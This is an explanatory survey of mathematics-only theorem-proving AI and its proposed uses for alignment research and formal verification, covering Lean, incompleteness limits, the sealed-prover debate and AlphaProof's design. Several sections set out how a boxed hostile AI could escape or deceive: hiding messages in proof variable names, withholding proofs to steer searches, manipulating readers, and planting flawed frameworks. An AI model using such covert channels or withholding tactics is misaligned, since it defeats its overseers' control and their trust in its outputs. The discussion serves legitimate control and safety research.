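# Mathematics-only AI systems and what they could do for alignment theory and verification

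## What a proof-only system is and what is asked of it

A proof-only system is an AI system that takes a mathematical claim, written in a language with exact rules, and returns either a proof of the claim or a proof that it is false. It has no knowledge of the world, such as news, chemistry or facts about people. Many AI systems that do mathematics are broader. Some are math-specialized systems, which developers train mainly for mathematics but may build on a model trained on general text. Others are general models, which are trained on broad text and code and can also prove theorems.

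Proof-only systems are of interest for AI safety because people can check a proof without trusting its source. A valid proof is still valid even if it comes from a machine with hostile goals. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds a safety programme on this unusual property.

### Formal statements and proof assistants

Mathematicians usually write in prose mixed with symbols and leave many steps to the reader. A formal statement is a claim written in the language of a formal system, whose axioms and rules of inference settle in advance what counts as a proof of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows one of the rules. An algorithm can then decide whether any given finite list of formulas is a proof.

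A proof assistant is software in which people write formal statements and proofs so that a machine can check them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are three examples. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives a minimal theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

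The word `theorem` introduces a claim that needs a proof, and `symmetry_example` is the claim's name. The part `(a b : Nat)` introduces two arbitrary natural numbers. The hypothesis `(h : a = b)` assumes that the two numbers are equal and labels that assumption `h`. The conclusion, `b = a`, comes after the next colon. Together, these parts make up the formal statement.

The proof begins after `:=`. The word `by` introduces tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. The only tactic here, `exact`, supplies the evidence `h.symm`, which is the hypothesis `h` with its two sides swapped. `exact h` would fail because `h` is evidence for a = b and the goal is b = a.

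Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". The university lecture *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* describes what proofs of different kinds of statements look like under this approach. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof that something exists is also a pair, containing the thing itself and a proof that it has the required property.

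Checking a proof therefore comes down to checking a type, and a small program called the kernel does this. The kernel works out the type of the proof object and compares it with the statement. If they match, it accepts the proof. Everything else in Lean sits outside the kernel, including the tactics, the editor and any AI system that writes the proofs. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel for people who want to write checkers of their own, users need not trust tactics at all, however complicated they are, since a tactic has to end in an object that the kernel can check. This design has a name, the de Bruijn criterion, and it is what makes room for a proof-only system. A proof that a neural network found by opaque means goes through the same test as one that a student typed. (Kernels can contain errors too, so the trust shrinks without vanishing.)

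### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that Metamath, another proof system, has a checker only 300 lines of Python long. It can check any proof in standard set theory in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof is harder, because a proof is a string of symbols and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed.

Their remedy is to split the problem. If a proof of length 2*n* breaks into two independent halves, the search covers 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million instead of about a trillion. But someone has to guess the right halfway point, and much of the skill in mathematics consists of making such guesses. Even a beginner's theorem requires one. To prove that *m* × *n* is even whenever *n* is even, the prover must produce a number whose double is *m* × *n*. Once somebody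 proposes *m* × *k*, where *n* = 2*k*, the remaining steps are routine.

Finding a proof is also harder than checking one in principle. A computer could check all strings in order of length, and it would eventually reach a proof if one exists. But in any consistent system with enough arithmetic, no algorithm can tell for every statement whether a proof exists, so there is no general rule for when to stop searching.

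### Writing the statement, finding the proof, checking the proof

Any use of a prover involves these three jobs, and a proof-only system does only the middle one.

People must first write the statement to be proved, and this is where they connect the mathematics to what they care about. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and Lean checks only the former. If someone had mistakenly typed the conclusion of the example above as `a = a`, a prover would have returned a correct but useless proof. Expert mathematicians also find writing statements difficult. By Tan's account, the team behind the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a frontier result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, needed a month just to write the key intermediate statement in Lean.

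Until recently, human specialists had to find the proofs. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, explains in Asterisk that a proof assistant in effect "can only check" a proof, while an automated prover would also have to come up with the argument. Verifying software usually takes three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, according to Tan. AI is now taking over the work of finding proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 with proofs that Lean had checked, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, has since proved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

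The kernel checks the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work similarly in their own scheme. Humans, with AI assistance, control what the system must satisfy. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker.

### Three proposed uses

One proposal is to have such systems prove theorems for alignment theory. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the objectives its designers intend, and of telling whether it does. Some of the research on this problem is mathematical. In agent foundations, for example, researchers study what goals, beliefs, reasoning and agency are in idealized agents, hoping the answers also apply to real ones. A researcher in this field might define a class of agents, conjecture that every agent in the class keeps its goal when it learns something new, and give the conjecture to a prover. The prover can work from the definitions alone,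 but the researcher still has to judge whether they capture anything about real AI systems.

Another proposal is to prove properties of learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code. Once training has ended, a standard neural network is a fixed, finite sequence of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, so "for every input in this range, the output stays below that value" is an ordinary mathematical claim. Opinions differ on how far this approach can go. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. They propose using AI tools to extract the algorithm that a network has learned, rewrite it as conventional code, and prove properties of that code.

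The remaining proposal is verified code for systems where a fault could do great damage. The task is to prove that a program meets its specification, a formal account of what the program must do. This proposal has the longest record of the three. The operating-system kernel seL4 comes with proofs in Isabelle, and Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for access permissions. Verified code matters for AI safety because an AI system that is good at breaking into computers can do less harm when the computers have no security holes. Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and build hardware that runs only programs carrying a proof of compliance. Tan describes a much more limited use today, in which verification protects a few components such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography, and the software around them ships without proofs.

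### What no prover can do

Two theorems from the twentieth century limit every prover, human or machine, and both come up regularly as reasons why verified AI cannot work.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system in which one can do a modest amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute, some of which are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theorem is about provability in one particular system, and doesn't show that certain truths are beyond proof altogether, as people often think. A statement without a proof in one system trivially has a proof in another, such as one that adopts it as an axiom, though adopting it gives no reason to believe it. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, so incompleteness seldom affects working mathematicians. Some useful theories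 are complete, including the elementary theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, for which an algorithm can decide every statement.

A proof-only system can return a proof, a disproof, or no answer. When it returns no answer, the user cannot always tell whether the problem was too hard or the axioms do not settle it.

Rice's theorem covers yes-or-no questions about what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI and gives an informal argument for it. Suppose a verifier V could take the code of any AI system and always report correctly whether all of the system's outputs were acceptable. An adversary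 could then write a program that runs V on the program's own code, emits a forbidden output if V reports "aligned", and produces only acceptable outputs if V reports "misaligned". V is wrong about this program either way, so no such V can exist.

The words that carry the weight are "for every program". Rice's theorem excludes a single method that settles all cases. It does not exclude a proof about one program, and still less about a program whose author wrote it with a proof in mind. Tan has a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop: a counter *i* and a sum *s* both start at 0, and each pass raises *i* by one and then adds *i* to *s*, until *i* reaches *n*. The specification is that *s* ends up equal to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The proof rests on a fact that stays true throughout, *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2. It holds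 at the start, when both sides are 0. If it holds before a pass, the pass adds *i* + 1 to the sum, and

*i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2,

which is the same formula for the next value of the counter. When the loop stops, *i* equals *n* and the specification follows. This covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI. Designers can start from components with a proven property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems with that property. They also describe a cruder construction, a filter that tests each output and substitutes a harmless one if it fails. The filter works for any model that always finishes its computation, provided someone can write the test. They say writing the test is the main difficulty.

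Real computers are finite, but this helps less than one might hope. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, then there must be some way to violate it. This is right in principle, at least for an accurate formal model of the machine, because one could check every case. But there can be far too many cases to check. An input of *L* bits has 2*ᴸ* possible values, which is already about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits. A practical proof has to use structure in the program that makes it unnecessary to check most cases, and an arbitrary program may not have any.

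Gumbau Mezquita (2026) takes the opposite view. His preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a truly general AI system can never have lasting certification, because the flexibility that makes it general also makes it subject to Gödel's and Rice's theorems. He accepts that one can verify a single fixed system at a single moment, but says that if the system then rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the safety property still holds.

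This is correct as a statement about deciding every case, but a cautious developer does not need to decide every case and can refuse any rewrite without a proof. If the specification and the checker are sound, that rule never lets an unsafe version through, though it also rejects some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the sacrifices engineers must make because of his theorems, so the disagreement is partly over how much generality a system loses under such a rule. The theorems do not establish how often a safe and useful rewrite would lack a proof that anyone could find.

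## The proposal of a sealed theorem prover and the objection that it would be useless

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a dialogue between two invented characters to object that a prover could work as well as logic allows and still be of little use for AI safety. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked for years on the mathematics of alignment. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard axiom system for mathematics.

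### From answering questions to a single bit

Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that such a system is safe only if its designers can give it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, and that this goal is hard to formalize. Alice then adds one restriction after another.

| Alice's restriction | What it removes | Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Robot arms and other direct means of action | Currents in the transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
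| Three nested simulations and no information about the hardware | A way to learn how its computations affect those waves | It can manipulate the person who reads the answers |
| No information about humans | The knowledge it would need for manipulation | It may deduce a lot from its own code |
| Answers of only a few bits | Room for a persuasive message | The moment of the answer also carries information |
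| Answers at a fixed time | The signal in the timing | What interesting thing can anyone do with a few bits? |

Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world past the danger from AI. Bob says nobody could trust the answer, because a hostile system might pick the policy that helps a future hostile AI. Alice drops such questions and proposes that people choose theorems in advance and have the system send its proofs to a verifier, which would report 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Thermite would then destroy the verifier. Bob agrees that this "might actually work".

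The policy question and the theorem both have one-bit answers, but only the theorem's answer can be checked. A sound verifier never reports 1 for a theorem that has no proof. A 0 is much less informative because the system may have found a proof and withheld it, as Arbital's companion article *Safe but useless* points out.

### "Maybe a week or a month"

Bob objects that the final design would be useless. Alice would ask it about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, and she expects it to take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead if MIRI had always had the box, but he says his own would be "maybe a week or a month ahead". He says researchers in his field spend most of their time thinking up theorems. They very rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether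 it follows from the axioms, and when this has happened, it has lasted about seven days at most.

The first objection is that the box wouldn't speed up alignment theory much, and the second is that it wouldn't enable a pivotal act, meaning an action that by itself changes the outcome, for example by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Bob dismisses general mathematical progress because it only adds to a big pool of contributions. Someone who is content with ordinary contributions can ignore the second objection but still has to answer the first. The week or month is Yudkowsky's estimate from one institute's experience, and he gives no data for it.

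Arbital compares the sealed theorem prover to scissors with foam rubber around the blades. The scissors are probably safe and might cut clay, but nobody has found an important use for cutting clay.

Alice's last idea is to let the system suggest theorems. It might show researchers the form of a tiling agent, which is an agent that can build successors with the same goals. Bob thinks this makes the box dangerous again, because a hostile system could propose a framework whose decision-making has a hidden flaw, such as a weakness to blackmail, and researchers might build AI on it.

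### How much choice the system has

A system that picks one of *N* possible outputs can convey at most log₂ *N* bits by its choice.

A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and *k* verdicts carry at most *k* bits. If the theorem has no proof, the verifier will report 0 whatever the system does, so the system cannot affect the verdict. Timing can add many more bits. A system that can trigger a 1 at any second of a day, or never, has 86,401 options, or about 16.4 bits. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2010) removes this channel with a filter that accepts messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when it ends.

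Releasing the proof itself gives the system far more room. Suppose a Lean proof contains 100 internal variable names, and the system can choose each from a list of 1,000 words. The names make no difference to the kernel, so there are at least 1,000¹⁰⁰ valid versions, and

log₂(1,000¹⁰⁰) = 100 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 997 bits,

enough for about 125 characters of text. Christiano's own example is a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis that also encodes a threat.

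If the system also proposes the theorems, then everything on the page is its choice. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, can hold up to 24,000 bits. Researchers would also act on what the page proposes, whereas few people would look for a message in variable names. (These figures limit how much the system can choose, and say little about how much harm a choice can do. The policy question needed only one bit.)

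The operator can get a long proof out of the box without giving the system this freedom, by asking for the shortest proof and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in dictionary order. Only one proof fits, so the system has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of choice. Christiano shows how to recover this proof from yes-or-no verdicts. The operator asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. The operator then asks whether a proof of that length starts with 0, and finds each later bit in the same way. The whole process takes about two questions per bit of the proof. A reader's comment on Arbital describes the same trick and points out that the box is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. One-bit outputs can therefore in principle yield designs and programs as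 well as verdicts, as long as someone can write down the test that a solution must pass.

This procedure fails if the system withholds proofs selectively. By pretending that it can't find the shorter ones, it can lead the search to whichever valid proof it prefers, which restores all the freedom the procedure was meant to remove. Christiano tried to prevent this with incentives. The operator would create a new system for each question, reward it for a proof and destroy it otherwise. In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that the separate systems might coordinate without communicating, by predicting each other's behaviour. Another commenter, jimrandomh, answered that a system that cares above all about its own reward has nothing to gain from coordinating, but thought it very unlikely that a real system would have exactly those preferences. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't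 work at all".

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes a stronger check, the interactive proof. A verifier with little computing power puts a series of partly random questions to a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier can then confirm a "no" as well as a "yes", including the claim that no shorter proof exists, with only a tiny chance of error. This stops the system from passing off a refusal as a "no". The system can still refuse to answer, though, and might use its refusals to steer people towards other questions, which the article calls a potentially fatal obstacle. One remedy it offers is to fix in advance which question follows each possible response.

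The article's list of uses shows that the difficulty moves to stating problems mathematically. A sealed prover could design software and hardware to a specification, find security holes and break ciphers. These abilities would bring its owner money and power, and would be dangerous in the wrong hands no matter how little the prover knew about the world, but according to the article they would not be pivotal. Designing molecular machines might be, if anyone could specify them mathematically. For alignment, the main obstacle is that nobody has defined the questions mathematically.

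A more useful system therefore exposes people to more risk mainly when they can't say precisely what they want. If their request is precise enough, it can determine every bit of a million-bit answer, leaving the system nothing to choose. Otherwise the system has to choose for them, and a hostile system could do its damage through the same choice that makes it helpful. According to Bob, alignment theorists usually can't say precisely what they want.

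### Hobson's search for programs worth studying

In *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, Donald Hobson proposes training a model by having it try to prove or disprove random formal statements. People then type in definitions of common concepts, including what a computer program is and how it behaves, but no proofs. They give the model a simple toy problem and let it choose short programs that solve the problem and about which many short theorems hold. Hobson hopes these programs will show something general about how AI can work.

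Hobson expects the first results to be trivial, so he proposes filters. The search could ignore theorems that also hold for trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. It could also ignore theorems with proofs of only a few lines, and theorems that a separately trained model with a tenth of the parameters can prove.

Hobson argues for the model's safety on the grounds that its training is unlikely to give it aims of its own, which Bob's worry about smuggled flaws depends on. The model has little information about human psychology, physics or its own processor, and training gives it almost no reason to work out who is asking or why. Hobson is much more worried about the programs the model writes. He says it is "absolutely not safe" to run them with large amounts of computing power, and wants people only to read them, on machines that have no software capable of running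 them.

The plan is an untested sketch, and its measure of interest is a weak point. A program that reverses a list also has many short theorems that have nothing to do with agents: reversing twice gives back the original, the length stays the same, and the first item becomes the last. The filters would remove some of these results, but a person would still have to recognize an important theorem.

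### Kosoy's case for faster proofs

Vanessa Kosoy leads a research programme that seeks alignment guarantees in the form of theorems about learning agents, and she doesn't need the system to choose what to study. After AlphaProof's result in 2024, she wrote that if AI proof assistants (AI that finds proofs) became good enough, they would "supercharge" agent foundations and might make the difference between success and failure. She also likes that such tools get better as AI does, so they would help most when the danger is greatest.

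Kosoy agrees that much of the research is a search for the right formalization, but she calls obtaining proofs "a critical arc in the loop". For example, a researcher might conjecture that every agent in some class keeps its goal. If the prover finds a counterexample, the definition of the class may be wrong, and the researcher can change it and try again. When each attempt takes a day instead of a month, the researcher can try many more definitions.

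This is a good answer to Bob's estimate, which counts the time researchers spent waiting for proofs of theorems they had already stated but leaves out theorems nobody bothered to state because a proof would have taken too long. How much these add depends on how much of the loop is proving. One reply to Kosoy was that the benefit lasts only until proof search is plentiful and the bottlenecks are elsewhere.

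Kosoy also acknowledged in her comment that provers might make AI in general more capable. She expected this effect to be weak, because theorems were not the main driver of AI progress at the time. A critic replied that the methods behind the provers were a greater risk than the proofs. Companies could use the same methods to build general models that reason better, which would bring dangerous systems closer. Google DeepMind had tested a natural-language reasoning system, built on its general model Gemini, as part of the same Olympiad work. Kosoy conceded that some techniques might transfer, but she could easily imagine a responsible developer doing more good than harm by keeping its techniques and code secret and perhaps offering the prover only to selected people. She also edited her original comment to say that she wasn't endorsing work on provers at DeepMind and had in mind a hypothetical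 safety-conscious project. Her critic doubted that anyone could do this outside a large company, since the research might need enormous computing power, and thought that the ideas would probably spread if the work were done inside one.

### Doubts about decisive work

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses a "mathematician AGI" that knows all about mathematics and nothing about the real world. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) He thinks it would be hard to keep all information about the world from reaching the system, because if it can examine itself, it could guess that some agent built it. His more important objection is that he wouldn't know what to do with such a system. It would produce "lots of cool mathematical proofs" while some other group built a dangerous AGI.

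This again applies the pivotal-act standard, which counts against most research. Byrnes also says that solving the alignment problem would be a giant leap towards safety, so a prover that helped to solve it should have some value even by his standard. But he does not explain how a prover would help.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, asked for the same explanation in an online exchange. His opponents argued that an AI trained only on mathematics could hardly deduce that the physical world exists. Benson-Tilsen replied that people can't even secure computers against other people, and that an AI could break out of its software without knowing much about daily life. He then asked how anyone would get world-saving work out of a superhuman proof assistant. He guessed that if there is a way, people would have to understand the proofs, so the system would need to output much more than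 yes or no. One opponent conceded that he didn't expect world-saving results either, and claimed only that a narrow mathematical assistant could safely be more capable than a general AI.

### Which premises have aged

The box was imaginary when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue, but machines now settle open problems, and many of them are general models with none of Alice's restrictions. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia tried 700 open problems from a database of Erdős's conjectures and resolved four open questions. Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement that an internal version of its general model Astra had solved ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem and published Lean formalizations, but Willison notes that it didn't say how many other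 problems it had tried without success.

Bob's claim that the hard part is thinking up theorems has held up better. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Bertozzi and colleagues (2026) write that current provers do remarkably well on well-defined problems but are fundamentally limited at discovering new theorems and handling under-specified problems.

It is less clear than it was that stated problems are in short supply. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion thread from 2026, a mathematician announces a public repository of open problems in AI safety, with more than 100 pages of them in eight research agendas. Others in the thread doubt the value of such lists. One calls many of the field's problems either ill-defined or intractable. His or her example is reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. There is no such object to study, so someone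 must first decide by philosophical argument what properties it should have. A working mathematician agrees. Another participant doubts that anyone can point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter.

The problems in the repository came from Claude and GPT, two families of general models, while its founder was writing a survey. Researchers are therefore already going further than Alice proposed, by taking suggestions about what to prove from systems that have a wide output channel and a great deal of knowledge about people.

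General models have also weakened both sides of the argument over Kosoy's project. A new prover would add less to general capabilities now that large companies have strong provers, but alignment theorists need it less, since they can ask a general model for a proof and check it in Lean. The remaining reason to build a separate prover is isolation, which matters most for what Lean's kernel doesn't check, such as hidden messages in a proof or the choice of what to prove.

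## How theorem provers are built and how much of the world they need

Isolation may make a prover safer, but it may also make it weaker. How much weaker depends on what text the prover needs to be trained on. AlphaProof is a useful example because Google DeepMind built it around a network trained only on code and mathematical text. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's training in detail.

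### Proof search as a game

AlphaProof is modeled on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own games. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game with one player. A position consists of the goals that still need a proof and the hypotheses available for proving them. A move is a Lean tactic, written as text. Lean rejects the move or carries it out and returns the new position. The game ends when no goals remain or the program has used its allotted computation.

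A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the play by suggesting tactics for each position and estimating how many more steps the proof will take. DeepMind first trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, and went through this material roughly 50 times. The network then learned to imitate people from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Each example paired a position with the tactic a person had used there.

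To learn from its own proof attempts, the network needed many more problems than people have written in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many translations of each problem. Researchers call this autoformalization. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator was right 60% of the time overall, 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. Its errors did limited harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical claim, and AlphaProof can learn by proving or refuting it.

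Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proofs, only the part with the longest proof counts. Suppose a tactic splits a goal in two, and the parts take three and five more tactics. The score is −(1 + 5) = −6. If each part took four tactics, the total work would be the same but the score would be −5. The scoring therefore rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty. Lean alone checks whether a proof is complete, so the training needs no human judges. The network learns from successful proofs and disproofs, and DeepMind discards the failed attempts.

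AlphaProof can't try every tactic, so it has to choose which ones to explore. At each position, it follows the tactic with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *p*^(1/τ) · √*M* / (*N* + 1).

Here *p* is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, and τ is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities. *N* counts how often the search has already tried this tactic, *M* counts how often it has tried any tactic from this position, and *c* sets the weight on exploration. The second term is large for a promising tactic that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as *N* grows. *Q* is larger when the end of the proof seems closer. If the estimated number of remaining steps is *n*, then *Q* = γⁿ⁻¹ for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, *Q* is 1 for a tactic one step from the end and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for a tactic eleven steps from the end.

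After splitting a goal into parts, the search switches from favouring what looks easiest to favouring the part that looks hardest. Every part needs a proof, so work on the easy parts is wasted if the hard one can't be proved.

If even a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof trains again on variants of that problem. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, and a conventional program makes more variants through small systematic changes, for a total of hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then goes through the same training loop on the variants and the original problem.

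More computation produced more solutions in these results on past competition problems. A TPU is Google's AI chip, the Olympiad set excludes geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
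| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. It trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. It did not solve the other two, which were both in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

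These figures are now out of date. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the start-up Logical Intelligence claims 99.4% on the Putnam benchmark.

### Where Gemini comes in

AlphaProof's network has fairly little knowledge of the world, but the system around it relies on Gemini, which has more. Translating the training problems with Gemini took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 for the main training loop. Gemini also wrote most kinds of problem variants.

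The third use of Gemini was to propose answers. Some Olympiad problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property", and the prover needs a candidate answer before it can start. For the 2024 problems, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. All three problems that AlphaProof solved were of this type and also needed training on variants, so none of its Olympiad solutions came from the proving network alone.

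The operator of a sealed prover could do without some of this help. People could supply the candidate answers, and the search results in the table's first two rows don't depend on Gemini's variants. Without variants, AlphaProof still solved 43.7% of the past Olympiad problems. The longer runs with variants solved 58.3%, but the difference doesn't measure how much Gemini's knowledge helped, because those runs also used about a thousand times as much computation and the conventional program produced some of the variants.

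Even by itself, the network isn't completely ignorant of the world. Mathematical text includes word problems about trains and prices. Public code is a bigger problem because it includes comments, names and dates, as well as a lot of information about how computers and networks work. Someone trying to keep an AI system from breaking out of its computer would want to withhold exactly that information. DeepMind had no reason to filter out this information, because its goal was to build a strong prover.

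### From bare axioms to general models

Lean's built-in tactics contain less information about the world than any other prover, because people wrote their rules by hand instead of training them on text. They include solvers for linear inequalities and a general-purpose tool called `grind`.

Some learning systems also start without human training data. Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, begins with a randomly initialized network and the axioms of a small area of mathematics. It generates conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. It is trained to propose conjectures that are hard but that it can still prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves. Minimo uses no human text at any stage, so it clearly meets the condition. But its developers tested it only on elementary propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

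AlphaGeometry, the 2024 predecessor of the system that solved the Olympiad's geometry problem, shows that synthetic data can take a prover much further. Its developers generated random diagrams, used a conventional program to derive everything that followed from them, and trained a language model from scratch on about 100 million of the resulting theorems. The model suggests extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and the conventional program does the deductions. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, close to the level of a gold medallist, without any training on human prose. Plane geometry is an unusually favourable subject, however, because it has a small vocabulary and fast procedures for deriving consequences, which most of mathematics lacks.

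AlphaProof, trained on code and mathematical text, comes next in how much of the world it draws on. Provers built on language models draw on more. Letson and colleagues report that Goedel-Prover, Kimina Prover and DeepSeek-Prover all started as general-purpose models and were trained further on Lean. They also class Seed-Prover 1.5 and Harmonic's Aristotle as provers based on large language models.

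*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of these systems work. Goedel-Prover-V2 revises its proofs in response to Lean's error messages, and it beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with models 20 times smaller. Seed-Prover 1.5 adds library search, a way to break theorems into lemmas, and its own geometry engine. Aristotle alternates between searching for formal steps and reasoning informally. All of these systems are specialized for proving theorems, but that doesn't mean their knowledge is limited to mathematics. Training a general model on Lean proofs doesn't make it ignorant of the chemistry and human psychology it has read about.

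General models, such as Gemini, Claude and GPT, were trained on the most text, and many current provers are just one of these models run in a loop with Lean. Of all these systems, only the hand-written tactics, Minimo and the original AlphaGeometry clearly meet the mathematics-only condition, and none of them is a strong prover across mathematics.

### Specialized provers against general models

Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and return to it later. Letson and colleagues collected these gaps from 78 real Lean projects and tested provers on 1,000 of the gaps. Depending on the test, a prover had one attempt, had 32 independent attempts and needed one to succeed, or could revise a single proof up to 16 times using Lean's error messages.

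| Prover | One attempt | 32 attempts | Up to 16 rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of hand-written tactics | 8.4% | – | – |
| Kimina Prover 8B | 1.8% | 7.7% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 2.7% | 11.3% | – |
| Qwen 3 (general) | 5.0% | 8.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 6.2% | 13.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (general) | 7.8% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 10.8% | 20.5% | 27.9% |

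Gemini 3 Flash reached 30.3% when it had Lean's feedback and could search Lean's library. The specialized provers never got that feedback in this test, so Gemini's lead over Goedel-Prover's 11.3% can't be attributed to general knowledge alone. With 32 independent attempts each, Gemini scored 20.5% and Goedel-Prover 11.3%. Letson and colleagues give further reasons for caution: the specialized provers had trained mainly on competition problems and on older versions of Lean, and some provers of this kind expect a whole theorem rather than a gap in the middle of one.

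Surprisingly, the hand-written tactics solved more problems than any specialized prover did in one attempt, including some that none of the language models solved at all. The provers solved partly different sets of problems, and together they solved 35.7%.

Much of the general models' lead comes from revising proofs in response to Lean's feedback. Requena and colleagues built a simple prover around Claude Opus 4.5 and added one component at a time, testing each version on 100 Putnam problems. Feeding Lean's error messages back to the model helped most, followed by adding a memory in which the model keeps notes on its failed attempts. With its own notes, the model proved about 7% more theorems, at 20% lower cost, than when it was shown its last five attempts. Tools for searching Lean's library and the web helped less.

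This is encouraging for anyone who wants a prover with no information about the world, because Lean's error messages contain none. A sealed system could have the same feedback and the same notebook. But Requena and colleagues also found that stronger models gain the most from such a loop, so the loop doesn't make up for a weak model.

### The nine Erdős problems

The most direct comparison comes from DeepMind. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus on formal statements of 353 open Erdős problems. In this system, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts proofs in Lean and can pass the gaps to AlphaProof. Other models rank the drafts, and the best become starting points for new attempts.

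It solved 9 of the 353, or about 2.5%. Lean checked the proofs, and after each success experts confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original question. In two cases the original wording was ambiguous, so the system first proved a result about the wrong kind of density and then had to prove the corrected statement. The nine results belong to seven numbered problems. Two are variants of the main question, one of which Erdős did not pose. The cost was a few hundred dollars per problem, not counting the search through the other 344.

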